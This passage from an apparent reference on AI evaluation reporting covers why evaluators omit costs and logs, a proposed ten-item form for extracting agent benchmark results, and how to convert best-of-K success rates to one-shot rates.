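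The Princeton researchers want a basic requirement that evaluations repeat their runs and report how much each task's outcome varies between them. Their interest is in reliability, since an agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks is easier to use safely than one that fails an unpredictable 30% each time. The same information would also help with pooling, because the relationship between a one-shot rate and a best-of-K rate depends on how successes are spread across tasks.

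### Why evaluators leave things out

There is little direct evidence about why evaluators leave details out. Moghadasi and Ghaderi speculate that authors omit costs because the figures would make their results look expensive. They also think cost is the usual reason teams test on part of a benchmark without saying so, since running a full set of agent tasks can cost thousands of dollars per model. They found no false statements in the twelve papers, though, and every score of 0 was for an omission.

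If most omissions are oversights, software could prevent many of them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines for two harnesses, which automatically save the settings and total token use after each run. After the initial work, this takes an evaluator almost no effort. But drawing a success curve requires the tokens used on each task, not just the total for the run.

There are better reasons for withholding logs. The International Network notes that keeping questions private reduces the risk that models will have been trained on them. Logs of a successful cyberattack or of an answer about a dangerous pathogen could also help someone cause harm. Researchers who publish their code often don't publish logs. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. The developers of 83% had released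 code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result.

Evaluators with sensitive logs could instead publish a table with one row per run, giving the task number, the attempt number, whether the run succeeded and how many tokens it used. The table would have 500 rows for 100 tasks with five runs each, and it could leave out the questions and answers. A reviewer could use it to convert the score to a smaller token budget or a smaller K, but not to check the judge's decisions.

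### A form for extracting AI results

The form below adapts the dietary checklist to AI reports. It is this reference's proposal, and nobody has tested it. A reviewer would fill in one copy per result rather than per paper, because a paper may use different limits for different tests.

| Item | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Quantity | What the score is a share or average of, and what counts as success |
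| 2. Tasks | Benchmark version, number of tasks, and how the evaluators chose them if they did not use the full set |
| 3. System | Exact model, date of the run, platform, reasoning setting, harness, tools and safeguards |
| 4. Limits | Largest number of tokens, turns, minutes or dollars per task, and whether the model knew the limit |
| 5. Attempts | Runs per task, answers allowed per run, any feedback between answers, and the rule for combining them |
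| 6. Amount used | Average use per task, share of runs that reached the limit, and how the evaluators scored those runs |
| 7. Units | Which tokens count (read, written, reasoning, cached) and, for a rate, what the evaluators divided by |
| 8. Adjustment | Any correction for length, style or another variable, and the value at which it was held |
| 9. Judge | Who or what decided success, and its error rates for each system |
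| 10. Data | Whether averages, item-level outcomes or full logs are available |

For each item, the reviewer should also note whether the answer is stated, inferred (and from what), or missing. This matters most for item 5. Evaluators who allow one attempt may not think to say so, but a reviewer who treats every blank as "one" will sometimes mistake a best-of-K rate for a one-shot rate. The official WikiFact record shows that even a stated number can be wrong, so the reviewer should count the attempts where item-level data exist.

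Before searching for results, the reviewer should decide which items have to match. For a question about attack success, these might be items 1, 2, 5 and 9. For a comparison of agents, items 4 and 7 are also essential. The main analysis can include results that match and results that the reviewer can convert.

A missing answer does not always make a result useless, because the reviewer can sometimes work out the range of possible values. Suppose a report gives a success rate of 30% without stating the number of attempts, and the reviewer is confident that there were no more than ten. If there was one attempt, the one-shot rate is 30%. If there were ten and every request was equally likely to succeed, it is

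1 − (1 − 0.30)^(1/10) = 3.5%

The reviewer can run the analysis with both values for the missing number. If the conclusion holds either way, the number doesn't matter much. If the conclusion changes, the reviewer should ask the evaluators for the number or leave the result out.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi designed their five fields to take roughly an hour per paper, and this form would take longer because it requires more information. Two people should complete it independently, at least for a sample of the results. Ding and colleagues used a second coder and found less agreement on matters of interpretation, such as how autonomous a system was, than on factual matters, such as which files its developers had released. Most of the items above are similarly factual, but deciding what counts as a separate attempt will sometimes take judgement.
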